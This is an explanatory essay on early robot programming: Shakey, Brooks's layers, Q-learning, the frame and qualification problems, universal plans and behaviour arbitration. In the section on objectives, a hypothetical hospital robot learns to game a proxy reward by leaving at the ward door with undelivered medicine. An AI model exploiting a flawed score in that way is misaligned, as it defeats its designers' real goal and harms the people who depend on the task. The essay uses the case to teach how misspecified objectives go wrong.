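# Hand-written rules in early robots, and the difficulty of learning to change built-in objectives

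## How early robots were programmed

A mobile robot needs a way to turn sensor readings into movements. In the first decades of robotics, engineers mostly provided this by writing a program in advance. The program was a set of routines, called predefined behaviours, each with an action and a condition for activating it. Engineers found that no set of these behaviours suited every situation their robots encountered, and around 1990 some began to let robots adjust their behaviour from experience.

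To learn, a robot needs a way to tell which changes to its behavior are improvements. Engineers gave it a number to increase and wrote the formula for that number in advance. If the formula does not match what the engineers wanted, a robot that learns well gets better at the wrong thing, and it must somehow learn from later experience to override the formula. The phrase "learning away from a built-in objective" describes this problem but is not an established technical term.

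### Shakey and the sense-plan-act scheme

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on Shakey, a wheeled robot, from 1966 to 1972. It had a television camera, a range finder, whisker-like touch sensors and a radio link to a computer far too big for it to carry. Its control scheme is usually called sense-plan-act. The robot senses its surroundings, a program updates a description of the world, a planner searches for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal, and the robot carries out the sequence. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the project's technical reports.

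The description was a list of logical statements, 170 at the start of one set of experiments, such as INROOM(BOX1, RCLK), which means that box 1 is in the room with the clock. For each action the robot could take, the planner, STRIPS, stored what must be true before the action can start, what the action makes false, and what it makes true. STRIPS worked backwards from the goal. In Nilsson's example, the robot is in room R1, a box is in the adjoining room R2, and the goal is to have a box in R1. Nothing in the description satisfies the goal, so STRIPS searches for an action that would supply the missing statement and finds "push the box through the door into R1". That action requires the robot to be in R2, which becomes the next thing to achieve. "Go through the door into R2" would achieve it, and its requirements are already met. The finished plan is to go through the door and then push the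 box into R1.

STRIPS chose the order of the steps in a plan, but engineers had written each step by hand. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) described a plan as a sequence of these preprogrammed actions. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a retrospective to which two of the robot's builders contributed, reproduces the table for going through a door. The program checks a column of conditions from the top, stops at the first true one, performs the action beside it and starts again. If the robot is in front of an open door, it drives through. If it is near an open door, it lines itself up. If it is near the door and its model does not record whether the door is open or closed, it takes a picture. If the door is closed, the routine stops and reports failure. In every other case, the robot drives to a point near the door. Because the program rechecks the conditions after each action,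 a robot that gets knocked out of line matches a different row on the next pass and continues from there.

A separate program, PLANEX, supervised execution, because events do not always go as planned. The SRI team designed a test of this, which they later carried out and filmed. An operator typed an English command to block a certain door with box 2. Another program translated the sentence into the formula BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2), and from then on the planner worked only towards that formula. While Shakey was under way, the experimenters put an extra box in front of a door on its route. The vision routines located the box and added it to the model. PLANEX then found that the same plan, with different rooms and doors filled in, still led to the goal, and Shakey took a detour through a computer room.

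The system also stored the plan in general form, with blanks for the rooms and boxes, and reused part of it for the next task. The SRI researchers suggested that this might be regarded as a form of learning, which seems fair, although it was very limited. Shakey could learn new sequences of its existing actions but no new actions, and it had no way to assess the formula that stated its goal.

The team engineered the rooms as much as the code, using plain floor tiles and even lighting, painting the blocks so that their edges would show up on camera, and fitting dark baseboards to mark where the walls met the floor. The hand-written tests still misfired. One vision routine checked for a clear path by looking for changes in brightness on the floor ahead, but at steep camera angles it picked up the texture of the tiles and wrongly reported obstacles. Ignoring very short edges would fix this,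 but shadows and reflections could still trigger false alarms.

### Brooks's layers

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to the sense-plan-act chain. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), he pointed out that a robot built this way cannot run until engineers have built every stage, and that changing one stage tends to force changes in the stages next to it. He later added, in *New Approaches to Robotics*, that Shakey worked only because its rooms were carefully prepared, and that one pass through the cycle in such robots could often take from one to five minutes or more. But he acknowledged that twenty years later, no robot working in an ordinary office had matched everything Shakey did.

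Brooks instead divided the problem by what the robot should be able to do. The lowest layer makes the robot avoid objects, the next makes it wander, and the one above that makes it explore. Each layer links sensors to motors. The engineers build and debug the lowest layer, then leave it unchanged and add the next layer on top. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture.

The avoid layer treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance. One module added up the forces, and if the total was large enough, the robot turned and moved in the direction of the combined force. Another module halted the robot whenever something was directly ahead. The wander layer chose a random heading about every ten seconds and combined it with the same repulsive forces, so the robot steered around obstacles. The explore layer picked a distant open place and sent headings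 towards it to the wander layer's steering module, replacing the random ones.

Suppression coordinated the layers. A message from a higher layer arrived on a wire inside a lower one, blocked the usual message for a set time and took its place. The lower layer kept running throughout, so the halt reflex still worked when the wander layer's command replaced the avoid layer's. If a higher layer stopped sending messages, the lower layer's commands got through again. Any robot with several behaviours needs a method, called arbitration, for deciding which of them controls the motors when more than one could. Here the engineers had wired in a fixed order of priority.

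Brooks set out eight levels of competence, the highest of which involved reasoning about how objects behave. He had built the lowest two and part of the third, using sonar in place of a vision module that was not ready. The robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours and hit nothing, although Brooks noted that the moving obstacles had deliberately moved slowly. With only the avoid layer switched on, two people could herd it through doorways. With the explore layer on, a sonar error sometimes put the destination behind a wall. The pull of the destination and the push of the wall then roughly cancelled out, and the robot stood still until a module that detected idleness started a search for another destination.

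This robot is hard to rank against Shakey because they did such different things. Shakey could take an order to block a door and work out how. Brooks's robot could not take orders, but it could cope with people walking about in front of it, which most earlier projects had put off dealing with. The layered robot also contained no statement of what it was for, which is a more interesting difference for the question of objectives. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks stressed that simple parts without goals can produce behaviour that looks goal-directed. His examples include Tom and Jerry, two toy cars whose whole control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer drove a car towards anything that moved, and a lower one stopped it when something was too close. The car therefore followed people at a short distance, although no part of the program specified this and the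 purpose, if it was one, existed only in the designers' heads.

In both designs, engineers wrote the conditions and actions and chose the constants. Brooks noticed that his uncalibrated sonars and repulsion formulas made the robot overshoot slightly, into places where the avoid layer had to react. He remarked in passing that this might serve as a basis for adapting some of the parameters automatically. Learning methods take up the idea behind that remark, that a robot's own mistakes could be used to correct its program.

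### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program improves its choice of actions by trial and error. The *state* is the robot's description of its current circumstances, so two situations that its sensors cannot tell apart share a state. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state. The *reward* is a number the robot receives after an action, and it adjusts its actions to increase that number over time. A *policy* maps what the robot senses to what it does. Shakey's door table was a policy, and so were Brooks's layers taken together. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes the reward, and the robot learns the policy from experience.

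Q-learning is one of the simplest such methods. Christopher Watkins introduced it in his doctoral thesis of 1989, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave a detailed proof that it works under certain conditions. The program keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of how much reward will follow in the long run from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each action it corrects that estimate:

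$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward the robot has just received and $s'$ is the state it is now in. $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the highest estimate among the actions $a'$ available in that state. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The expression in square brackets is the gap between how good the action now looks and how good it looked before.

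Suppose a robot carrying medicines from a hospital pharmacy to the wards meets a bed parked in the corridor. Its estimate for steering around the bed is 2. It steers around, loses one point for the time this takes, and reaches a clear stretch of corridor where the best action has an estimate of 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the difference between the updated target and the old estimate is $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 2 = 6$, so the estimate rises by a tenth of that, from 2 to 2.6. After enough such encounters, steering around has the highest estimate for that state. The robot's policy is to pick the action with the highest estimate, so it then steers around beds even though nobody wrote a rule about them.

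Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, even if the robot takes a different one. Singh and colleagues therefore class it as "off-policy", and point out that off-policy methods can, at least in principle, keep exploration separate from control. A robot can try unusual actions to learn about them while its estimates still describe the best course it has found.

Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates converge to the true optimum with probability 1 if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and stores a separate table entry for each state-action pair. A physical robot faces too many possible situations to come close to trying everything, so the theorem is more useful as an ideal than as a guarantee about real robots. Researchers nevertheless had robots learning within a few years of the thesis, including the six-legged Genghis and the box-pushing OBELIX.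 More practice cannot correct a badly chosen reward, because "optimum" in the theorem means the most reward, and the proof holds whether that reward is sensible or foolish.

### Rule, built-in objective and intended goal

Once a robot learns, words like "goal" and "programming" can refer to three different things. A rule specifies what to do and when. A built-in objective is a reward, penalty or drive that specifies what gets scored, and the designer fixes it before learning starts. The intended goal is everything the designer wants to happen, including what was never written down. A rule is right if following it serves the intended goal, and an objective is right if a higher score means that more of the goal has been achieved. Any one of the three can be wrong while the other two are right, as in the example of the hospital robot.

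Suppose the robot has a hand-written rule to stop at obstacles and wait until the way is clear. Its objective gives ten points whenever a nurse takes a parcel from the tray and subtracts a point for each stretch of time spent on a delivery. The hospital wants patients to get their medicines promptly. One night somebody leaves a bed across half the corridor, and the robot stops and waits until morning. The rule is wrong, but the objective correctly subtracts points all night, and the hospital's wishes are reasonable. An engineer can add a rule for going around beds, or the robot can use Q-learning to find one from the lost points.

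Suppose the rules are good, and one of them keeps the robot at the nurses' station until somebody takes the parcel. The tray has no sensor, so the designer counts a delivery as soon as the robot reaches the ward door. Arrival is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing wanted, and here it makes the objective wrong. This does no harm while the robot runs on hand-written rules, because the score is only logged. But if the hospital switches learning on, waiting for a nurse loses points and earns none, so the robot learns to abandon the waiting rule. It touches the ward door and leaves with the parcel still on its tray.

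The goal itself can also be wrong. Suppose the pharmacy manager wants deliveries made in strict order of request. The rules implement this order and the score measures it exactly, but an urgent antibiotic waits behind a box of vitamin tablets. If the manager would have put the antibiotic first when asked, then doing so was part of the intended goal, and the fault lies in the objective. The goal is wrong only if the manager would have insisted on the order of request. In that case the remedy is to persuade the manager, since the robot is already doing what its owner wants.

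Changing a rule is therefore a different problem from changing an objective. Whoever changes a rule can judge it by whether the robot scores better, and Q-learning makes that comparison numerically. The learner has no such standard for judging its objective. The Q-learning update takes $r$ as given and never adjusts it, so more practice under the arrival score only reinforces the robot's habit of leaving at the door. Evidence against the score has to come from elsewhere, such as a nurse's complaint or a new sensor on the tray, and there must be some way for it to change or override $r$. Brooks's wandering robot did not have this problem because it had no score. The problem arises when engineers use learning to find the rules they could not write themselves.

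## Why a finite set of rules leaves situations uncovered

Engineers who write a robot's rules in advance want high coverage, meaning that the rules give an acceptable action in most situations the robot meets in use. The argument that the rules will leave gaps has four premises. A working robot can meet a very large number of different situations. Its designer foresees only some of them. One general rule can replace many specific ones, but only if the same action is right in every case it covers. The sensors sometimes give identical readings in two situations that need different actions, and no rule that depends only on those readings can be right in both. These premises hold better for some robots than for others, and the argument is very weak for a few machines.

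### How many states there are

Suppose the hospital delivery robot has sensors that supply eighteen yes-or-no readings, such as whether the bumper is touching something and whether there is an object within half a metre on the left. Each combination of readings is a state, so there are $2^{18}$, or 262,144, states. An engineer who spent one minute choosing an action for each state would need 546 eight-hour days to finish. Each extra reading doubles the number of states, so ten more would multiply it by 1,024. Even a black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels has about $10^{30}$ possible states.

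This count is too high because the readings depend on each other. An object within half a metre is also within two metres, so a robot with a near and a far reading for the same direction can produce only three of the four combinations. If the eighteen readings come from nine such pairs, only $3^9$, or 19,683, states are possible. Physical constraints can shrink the table a great deal, but 19,683 states are still more than anyone wants to fill in by hand.

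In another respect the count is too low, because it includes only the possible patterns of sensor readings, not the different situations that can produce the same pattern. A parked bed and a group of visitors may produce the same eighteen readings, but the robot should steer around the bed and wait for the visitors to move.

In *Modularity and Specialized Learning*, Joanna Bryson points out that a robot has no time to search through all its possible actions while it is running, so most of the search has to happen earlier. Evolution did that work for animals over billions of years, but a robot's designer has to anticipate the contingencies that matter. Bryson adds that a robot can best acquire some of the knowledge itself, particularly about the quirks of its own body and surroundings. No designer, however imaginative, can know in advance that one wheel of a particular robot will wear faster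 than the other, or that a hospital ward will start keeping its linen baskets in the corridor next spring.

Engineers can at least list the failures they have already seen. *Critical Analysis of Programming in Societies of Behaviors* (Cudhea, 1986) describes a vehicle controller by David Payton of the Hughes AI Center, in which a set of behaviours could carry a list of known failure conditions, each with a recovery behaviour to run when it occurred. Common failures get listed first, and how much the rare ones matter depends on how often the robot acts and how serious a mistake is. A robot that handles 99% of its encounters acceptably and has 200 encounters a day goes wrong twice a day. At 99.9%, it goes wrong once every five days. A hospital might tolerate that rate if the result is a late parcel, but not if it is a collision with a patient.

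### What a single rule can cover

Engineers write rules that each cover many lines of the table by leaving out any reading that makes no difference to the action. Circuit designers call such a reading a "don't care". The rule "if the front bumper is touching something, back up" tests only one of the eighteen readings, so it covers half of the table, or 131,072 states. In general, a rule that tests $k$ readings covers $2^{18-k}$ states. Shakey's table for going through a door had only five rows, but it gave an action for every state because the last row applied whenever the others did not.

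The single rule "whatever happens, stop" would give a robot an action in every state, but it is harder to guarantee that the action is acceptable. Suppose the robot's rule is to back up when it touches something. If the robot has its back to a staircase, backing up could send it down the stairs, so the condition must also include a reading from a sensor that detects the floor behind it. The amended rule covers 65,536 states, and the engineer has to find another action for the 65,536 that it no longer covers. Each such exception adds another reading to the condition and halves the number of states the rule covers.

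In the worst case, no reading can be left out. One example is a robot that should move when an odd number of its eighteen readings are "yes" and stay put otherwise. Changing any single reading changes the right action, so a rule that ignores even one reading is wrong half the time. The engineer needs a separate rule for each of the 131,072 odd cases, plus a catch-all for the rest. The example is artificial, but it shows that the number of rules an engineer needs depends on whether similar states share the same right action, not just on how many states there are. Similar states mostly do share the same right action when a robot follows a corridor, where a wall slightly closer on the left calls for slightly more steering to the right. In chess they often do not, because moving one piece by one square can change the best move.

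In the same example, a circuit of 17 simple gates can compute whether the number of "yes" readings is odd. The first gate compares two readings, and each later gate compares the previous result with the next reading. A task that needs more than a hundred thousand if-then rules may therefore have a very short program of another kind.

### Situations that look the same to the sensors

Bryson describes a robot that patrols the corridors of an office. To cover the whole floor, it has to pass through one junction more than once per patrol and take a different exit each time. The junction looks the same on every pass, so the robot cannot choose the right exit from what it senses alone. Researchers call this *perceptual aliasing*. They first treated it as a defect of perception, but Bryson regards it as a characteristic of the world.

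Aliasing puts a ceiling on coverage for any robot that chooses its action from its current readings alone:

$$C_{\max} = \sum_{o} p(o)\,\max_{a} P(a \text{ is acceptable} \mid o)$$

Here $o$ is a pattern of readings, $p(o)$ is the share of the robot's decisions in which that pattern occurs, and the maximum is reached by the action $a$ that is most often acceptable when $o$ occurs. Suppose the patrol robot makes a tenth of its decisions at the junction, and left and right are each correct half the time. Even if all its other rules are perfect, its coverage cannot exceed $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, or 95%. Adding more rules does not help, because any rule that tests the same readings responds to both situations in the same way. The engineer has to add a sensor or give the robot some memory.

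Simple memory can help a robot cope with misleading sensors. Bryson programmed a sixteen-sided robot whose sonar was accurate from about 20 centimetres to 6 metres, except that stray reflections sometimes made objects seem to jump nearer or farther. The program ignored a sudden jump until two more readings confirmed it. Infrared sensors covered the last 24 centimetres or so, but the colour of a surface affected their readings, and only the bumpers detected some obstacles. A bumper reading disappears as soon as the robot backs away, so a robot without memory would drive into the same obstacle again. Bryson's program stored the approximate position of each bump and steered around it. It discarded the record after a few yards because by then the robot's estimate of its own position had drifted too far. These fixes worked, but each dealt with one problem that Bryson had already noticed.

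### Three ways for rules to fail

Sometimes no rule applies. A delivery robot might have one rule for open doors and another for closed doors. If somebody props a door half open, neither condition holds, so the robot stands still.

A robot can also apply the wrong rule. A matt black cupboard reflects too little infrared for the sensor to register, so the robot follows its rule for a clear path and drives into the cupboard.

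Even when a robot applies the right rule, the result can be unexpected. For example, it may push open a swing door, as it should, and knock over a drip stand that somebody left on the other side.

A missing rule is the easiest failure to deal with, because the program can detect that no condition holds and call for help. Adding a catch-all rule removes that signal, and the robot may then take the wrong action in situations the other rules don't cover. When a wrong rule fires, the program runs as usual. The robot can detect an unexpected effect only by checking its surroundings again afterwards, as Shakey did when it retested its conditions after each action.

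Writing a more careful condition can prevent a particular unexpected effect, but there is no obvious place to stop, because the conditions on which an action depends form an open-ended list. The computer scientist John McCarthy named this the qualification problem. His example was crossing a river by boat. If it is a rowboat, the oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and compatible with each other, and the boat must not leak. A rule that included every such condition would be almost impossible to apply.

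McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program to choose its actions by deducing from formal statements which strategy would reach its goal. The problem arose because such a program needs explicit statements about what each action requires and what it does. McCarthy later developed one remedy, circumscription, in which the program assumes that it has all the relevant facts. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy calls the resulting conclusions conjectures, and suggests that a program might act on them immediately or first look for further facts that could change the plan. A robot can then try to cross a river by boat without first proving that no monster is waiting in the water. Circumscription makes the assumption explicit and easy to withdraw, but it cannot supply a relevant fact that the designer left out and the sensors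 do not report.

The *frame problem* concerns the opposite omission, the things that an action leaves unchanged. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* traces the logical version to McCarthy and Hayes and separates it from a broader philosophical problem with the same name. If a logical description includes only the rule that driving to the ward changes the robot's position, it doesn't follow that the parcel is still on the tray or that the lift still works. An engineer would also have to state that driving affects neither. With 20 actions and 100 facts, the engineer might have to write close to 2,000 such statements.

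STRIPS, Shakey's planner, avoided most of this work by assuming that an action changed only what its description listed. This assumption is reasonable, but it makes the model wrong whenever the engineer forgets an effect. If the robot pushes a box with a cup on it into the next room, the cup moves too, but a model that lists only the box still places the cup in the old room. Researchers call the difficulty of listing all such indirect effects the ramification problem. Brooks's wandering robot largely avoided the frame problem because it kept sensing the world instead of predicting it. It still faced the qualification problem, since "move away from the obstacle" also depends on conditions that nobody wrote down, such as wheels that grip the floor.

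### The dispute over universal plans

In the late 1980s, researchers disagreed about whether a robot could carry a *universal plan*, a table that gives an action for every state. Until then, engineers had programmed quick reactions by hand. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed using a program to generate these reactions. The engineer supplies a goal and a description of each action, and the planner works out a reaction for every anticipated situation. At run time, the robot chooses its action by looking up the current state, so if somebody undoes its work, it continues from the new state.

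This would spare engineers from imagining situations one by one, but it would not remove the qualification problem, because the planner can cover only what the action descriptions allow for. The critics focused instead on the size of the table.

Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), imagined a robot with $n$ yes-or-no sensors and $a$ basic actions. Each of the $2^n$ states can go with any of $2^a$ combinations of actions, so there are $(2^a)^{2^n}$ different universal plans. He then counted the electronic circuits that could store one. In a circuit of $g$ gates with two inputs each, every gate is one of 16 types. There are also $2g+a$ connections to make, each from one of $g+n$ signals. The number of different circuits is therefore at most

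$$16^{g}\,(g+n)^{2g+a}$$

Different plans cannot share a circuit, so there must be at least as many circuits as plans. Ginsberg concluded that the expected number of gates per plan grows on the order of $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of readings. For a single yes-or-no decision, his inequality gives about 8,700 gates with eighteen readings, which an ordinary chip of the time could hold, and about 15 billion with forty.

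Ginsberg's proof assumes that the readings always contain enough information to determine the right action, which favors universal plans because it ignores aliasing. It also assumes that every combination of readings can occur, which counts against them and is not always true, as the near and far sensors show. More importantly, the result describes a typical plan among all the mathematically possible ones. Most of those would make a robot behave at random, and a useful plan might be far simpler. Ginsberg accepted this in principle but thought his opponents had to show it.

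Ginsberg supported his pessimism with two examples. The first was the task of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". There are more than $9!$, or 362,880, situations, and he thought a table covering all of them was impractical unless the sensors reported something close to the answer. The second example was a scene from Schoppers in which a baby wanders about and moves the blocks. A person whose first block keeps disappearing might carry both blocks at once, or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the choice might depend on whose baby it is. The second example seems better, because the difficulty is recognising which facts are relevant, and a larger table does not help with that.

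David Chapman, who had built a program called Pengi with Philip Agre, replied in the same issue of the magazine with *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989). He argued that the counting argument would also prove vision impossible, since the number of possible images is exponential in the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that a program can exploit. His example was Blockhead, a program he wrote in a day that solved a version of the fruitcake problem with 45 blocks. The blocks have $45!$, or about $10^{56}$, arrangements, and Blockhead acted correctly in all of them with a central circuit of 152 gates.

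Blockhead copies a model stack of blocks. Its visual system has a few markers, which are pointers to places in the image. One marker goes to the bottom block of the model, and another finds a loose block with the same letter. If other blocks are on top of that one, Blockhead moves them to the table one at a time, whatever their letters. It then puts the block in place, moves the first marker up one level and repeats the routine. The "don't care" principle applies here on a very large scale, because nearly all of the $10^{56}$ arrangements differ in ways that Blockhead never has to check.

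The count of 152 gates excludes the visual system, which finds a block with a given letter on request. Chapman acknowledged that this system took the information directly from the simulation and did not process images. Ginsberg had already complained that another researcher solved the fruitcake problem by adding sensors designed for it, and a milder version of that complaint applies to Blockhead. Blockhead also remembers where its markers are, so it is not a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense and does not refute his theorem. It does show that the theorem is a poor guide to how large a useful program must be. Chapman conceded more about novelty. He listed among the best criticisms of Pengi that it did not improve with practice and could not recognize certain kinds of novel situation, and he suggested that an ability to learn skills might address both.

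Schoppers (1989) replied, in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, that storing reactions for whole classes of situations takes memory but saves time, and he wanted to use more memory without going to the extreme. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, rejected the assumption that sensor readings are independent and reported that in a world of $N$ blocks, with roughly $N^N$ states, his plans grew only in proportion to $N^3$. With ten blocks, $N^N$ is ten billion and $N^3$ is a thousand. The plans stayed smaller because their rules used variables. A rule such as "if something is on top of the block you need, remove it" works for any block, so the plan does not need a separate copy for each.

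A later proof showed a limit to such savings. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Jonsson and Backstrom judged that the earlier papers were ingenious but had not settled the question rigorously. They asked whether a universal plan can be small, fast and complete. A plan is small and fast if its size and running time grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and complete if the robot eventually reaches the goal from every state in which the goal is reachable. Jonsson and Backstrom constructed planning problems whose starting state encodes a logical formula, so that the robot can reach the goal only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A small, fast, complete plan, even one that uses variables, would solve this very hard logical problem efficiently, which would contradict a widely held conjecture in complexity theory.

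The problem is easy if the solution can be either large or slow. A giant table is fast, and a small planner that recalculates the shortest route before every step is complete but slow. The planner must find the shortest route because one that accepts any route can keep switching plans, turning the same fact on and off forever. The proof concerns planning problems in general. Some tasks, such as Blockhead's, have small and fast solutions, but engineers cannot assume that every task does.

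By the end, the two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ginsberg had never denied that it is practical to plan for all the reasonably likely contingencies. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that store the results of earlier planning for some situations. Theo-Agent, the system in Blythe and Mitchell's *On Becoming Reactive* (1989), stored results in this way. In two simulations and on a real mobile robot, it learned rules that replaced repeated calls to a slow planner. Because it could observe only part of its world, it could not always construct a plan that was guaranteed to work. Ginsberg thought that in unlikely situations the stored plans didn't cover, either the robot plans again or its abilities remain "permanently limited by design decisions". Neither reply gave a robot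 a way to discover that its action descriptions were wrong.

A universal plan is a kind of policy, and modern planning still relies on policies. The survey *AI Planning* (2024) defines the solution to one standard type of planning problem as a policy. To keep the discussion focused, it assumes that the state is fully observable.

### Getting by without a rule for every case

Engineers can also remove situations, which is often cheaper than adding rules. On a production line where every part arrives in the same position and a fence keeps people out, a short program may cover almost everything that happens. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, accepted that a robot can follow a plan without checking the results if its task is simple and its domain carefully engineered, but thought this unacceptable for more intelligent robots in unconstrained surroundings.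 Schoppers (1989), in *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, noted that such plans closely resemble process control programs, the software that runs industrial plants. The argument that there are too many situations to write rules for has little force in these places, because engineers can limit the number of situations in a way that a hospital cannot in its corridors.

Coarse rules can cope with varied surroundings that nobody controls. Brooks's repulsion formula worked for furniture arrangements he had never considered. A walking robot that lifts its leg higher whenever the leg hits something does not need to identify the object. Cudhea described how overlapping behaviours might deal with surprises. Each behaviour can be simple because others detect the cases it handles badly and take over when it fails, provided that they do not interfere with each other. Such rules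 succeed mainly where many different actions are acceptable and mistakes do little harm. If a robot vacuum cleaner turns away from a chair at an odd angle, it just cleans a different patch of carpet, but a delivery robot that turns into the wrong ward has failed at its task.

A different approach is to estimate the situation from a series of uncertain readings. The program keeps a probability for each possible situation, called its belief, and updates it after every movement and reading:

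$$b'(s') \propto P(z \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum gives the probability that the robot is in each place $s'$ after taking action $a$, given its old belief $b$. Multiplying by $P(z \mid s')$ gives more weight to places where the new reading $z$ is likely. The symbol $\propto$ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the delivery robot is in a corridor that runs in a loop around a courtyard, with five numbered positions and doors at positions 1, 2 and 4. Its door sensor is right 90% of the time, and at the start all five positions are equally likely. The robot detects a door, which raises the probability of each of the three door positions to 31%. A rule based only on the sensor could not narrow down the position any further. The robot then moves forward one position and detects another door. Only position 2 has a door and comes directly after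 another door, so its probability rises to 69%, while the other four are each at about 8%. After one more step and a reading of "no door", the probability that the robot is at position 3 is 87%. The formula that updates these probabilities works for every sequence of readings, so nobody has to write a separate rule for "door, door, no door".

Sebastian Thrun, a roboticist at Stanford University, was a prominent advocate of this approach and a critic of Brooks's. His team's car, Stanley, won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles across 212 kilometres of desert. In *Selling Nonapples* (2008), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls, in what he admits is a heavy paraphrase, Thrun saying that the key to the victory was combining probabilistic information from many sensors in a common representation of uncertainty. A commenter disputed Yudkowsky's claim that engineers had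 mostly abandoned Brooks's architecture, reporting that the leader of a winning robot football team had said the top teams all used it. The race itself is good evidence that a robot can cope with an unfamiliar course without a separate rule for each stretch of road, because the teams learned the exact course only two hours beforehand.

Probabilistic estimation handles aliasing well if the designer has listed the possible situations. If builders add a door at position 3, the formula still divides probability among the five positions on the old map, and the robot can become confident of the wrong one. Even an accurate belief doesn't determine what the robot should do next. Thrun wrote a programming language, CES, that addressed part of this problem by letting programmers leave parts of the code to be learned from training examples. According to Yudkowsky, Thrun used it to program a mail-delivery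 robot in 137 lines, with less than two hours of training, and said that comparable systems usually took at least a hundred times as much code.

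## Why more behaviours were harder to coordinate

Engineers who find a gap in a robot's rules can add a behaviour to fill it. The new behaviour may work perfectly on its own but still complicate arbitration, because its condition can hold at the same time as another behaviour's. With $n$ behaviours, the number of pairs that might conflict is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Any two behaviours can conflict, so the number of pairs to check rises from 10 with five behaviours to 190 with twenty, and a twenty-first adds another 20. Larger groups can also conflict, and twenty behaviours form 1,140 groups of three and over a million groups of two or more. Bryson claims that the work of programming arbitration grows exponentially with the number and complexity of the modules. Exponential growth matches the number of possible groups, but the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of behaviours.

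In practice there are fewer conflicts than this. Two behaviours can't conflict if they use different motors or if their conditions are never met at the same time. Brooks, in *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors*, expected many behaviours not to interfere with each other. An engineer who can rank all the behaviours in a single order of importance has even less to do, because adding a behaviour to a list of twenty only means choosing one of 21 places.

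A single ranking stops working when the order of importance depends on the circumstances. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* gives the example of a robot inspecting a railway track. Checking the last ten ties matters until the robot hears a train, and then getting off the track matters more. The robot still has to keep its balance while it does so, so the urgent behaviour can't switch off everything else.

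### Fixed priority

Suppose a robot has an avoid behaviour, which steers it away from anything its sonar detects nearby. Engineers add a push behaviour, which drives the robot forward when its camera finds a box directly ahead. The robot has to touch the box to push it, but to the sonar the box is just another obstacle. (A learning robot can face the same conflict if its reward includes a penalty for contact.)

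If avoid has priority, the robot approaches the box until the sonar registers it, and then turns away. The camera loses sight of the box, so push switches off and the box never moves. If push has priority, the box moves, but the robot keeps driving when somebody steps in from the side, because the box is still ahead. The engineer can add an exception that lets push override avoid only when nothing but the box is nearby. That requires a way to recognise the box, and probably another exception for when it jams against a wall.

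In Brooks's layered robot, a push layer would have to suppress the lowest layer's command to move away and inhibit its halt message, blocking the message for a set time without replacing it. Until the inhibition expired, the robot would not halt for a person's foot either.

Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone ran into this kind of dependence when they experimented with subsumption. Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* quotes their 1991 report. Upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so Hartley and Pipitone could not design the layers independently, and even a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle meant redesigning the whole controller. They also found that ranking one behaviour above another was sometimes artificial, and that sometimes the lower one should win. Brooks had said that an advantage of subsumption was that engineers never need to alter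 a finished layer. That may well be true of a robot that only avoids obstacles, wanders and explores, since all three behaviours benefit from not hitting anything.

### Adding motion vectors

Arkin (1989), in *Motor Schema-Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, combined behaviours without ranking them. Each active behaviour, which Arkin called a motor schema, produces a vector that gives a direction and a speed. The program adds the vectors together and the robot follows the result. Brooks's robot also added up forces, but Arkin made this the general method for combining behaviours.

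In Arkin's simulations, the strength of an obstacle's repulsion depended on the robot's distance $d$ from its centre:

$$F(d) = \begin{cases} 0 & d > S \\[4pt] G\,\dfrac{S-d}{S-R} & R < d \le S \\[4pt] \infty & d \le R \end{cases}$$

Here $R$ is the obstacle's radius, $S$ is the distance at which the repulsion begins, and $G$ is the gain, a constant that sets the repulsion's strength. Suppose the box has a radius of 0.3 metres, $S$ is 1.5 metres and $G$ is 1, and the push behaviour pulls the robot towards the box with a constant strength of 0.5. At 0.9 metres from the centre, the repulsion is $(1.5-0.9)/(1.5-0.3)$, which is also 0.5. The two arrows cancel out, and the robot stops 60 centimetres short of the box.

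The engineer could raise the pull to 1.2, which is stronger than the repulsion anywhere outside the box. But then the robot would also drive up to a person standing in its way, and it still couldn't push the box, because the repulsion becomes infinite at the surface. The repulsion has to be turned off for the box alone, so the engineer must again foresee the exception and give the robot a way to recognise it. Dellaert's lecture slides, *Behavior-Based Control*, treat pushing as a more complex problem that calls for specialised schemas.

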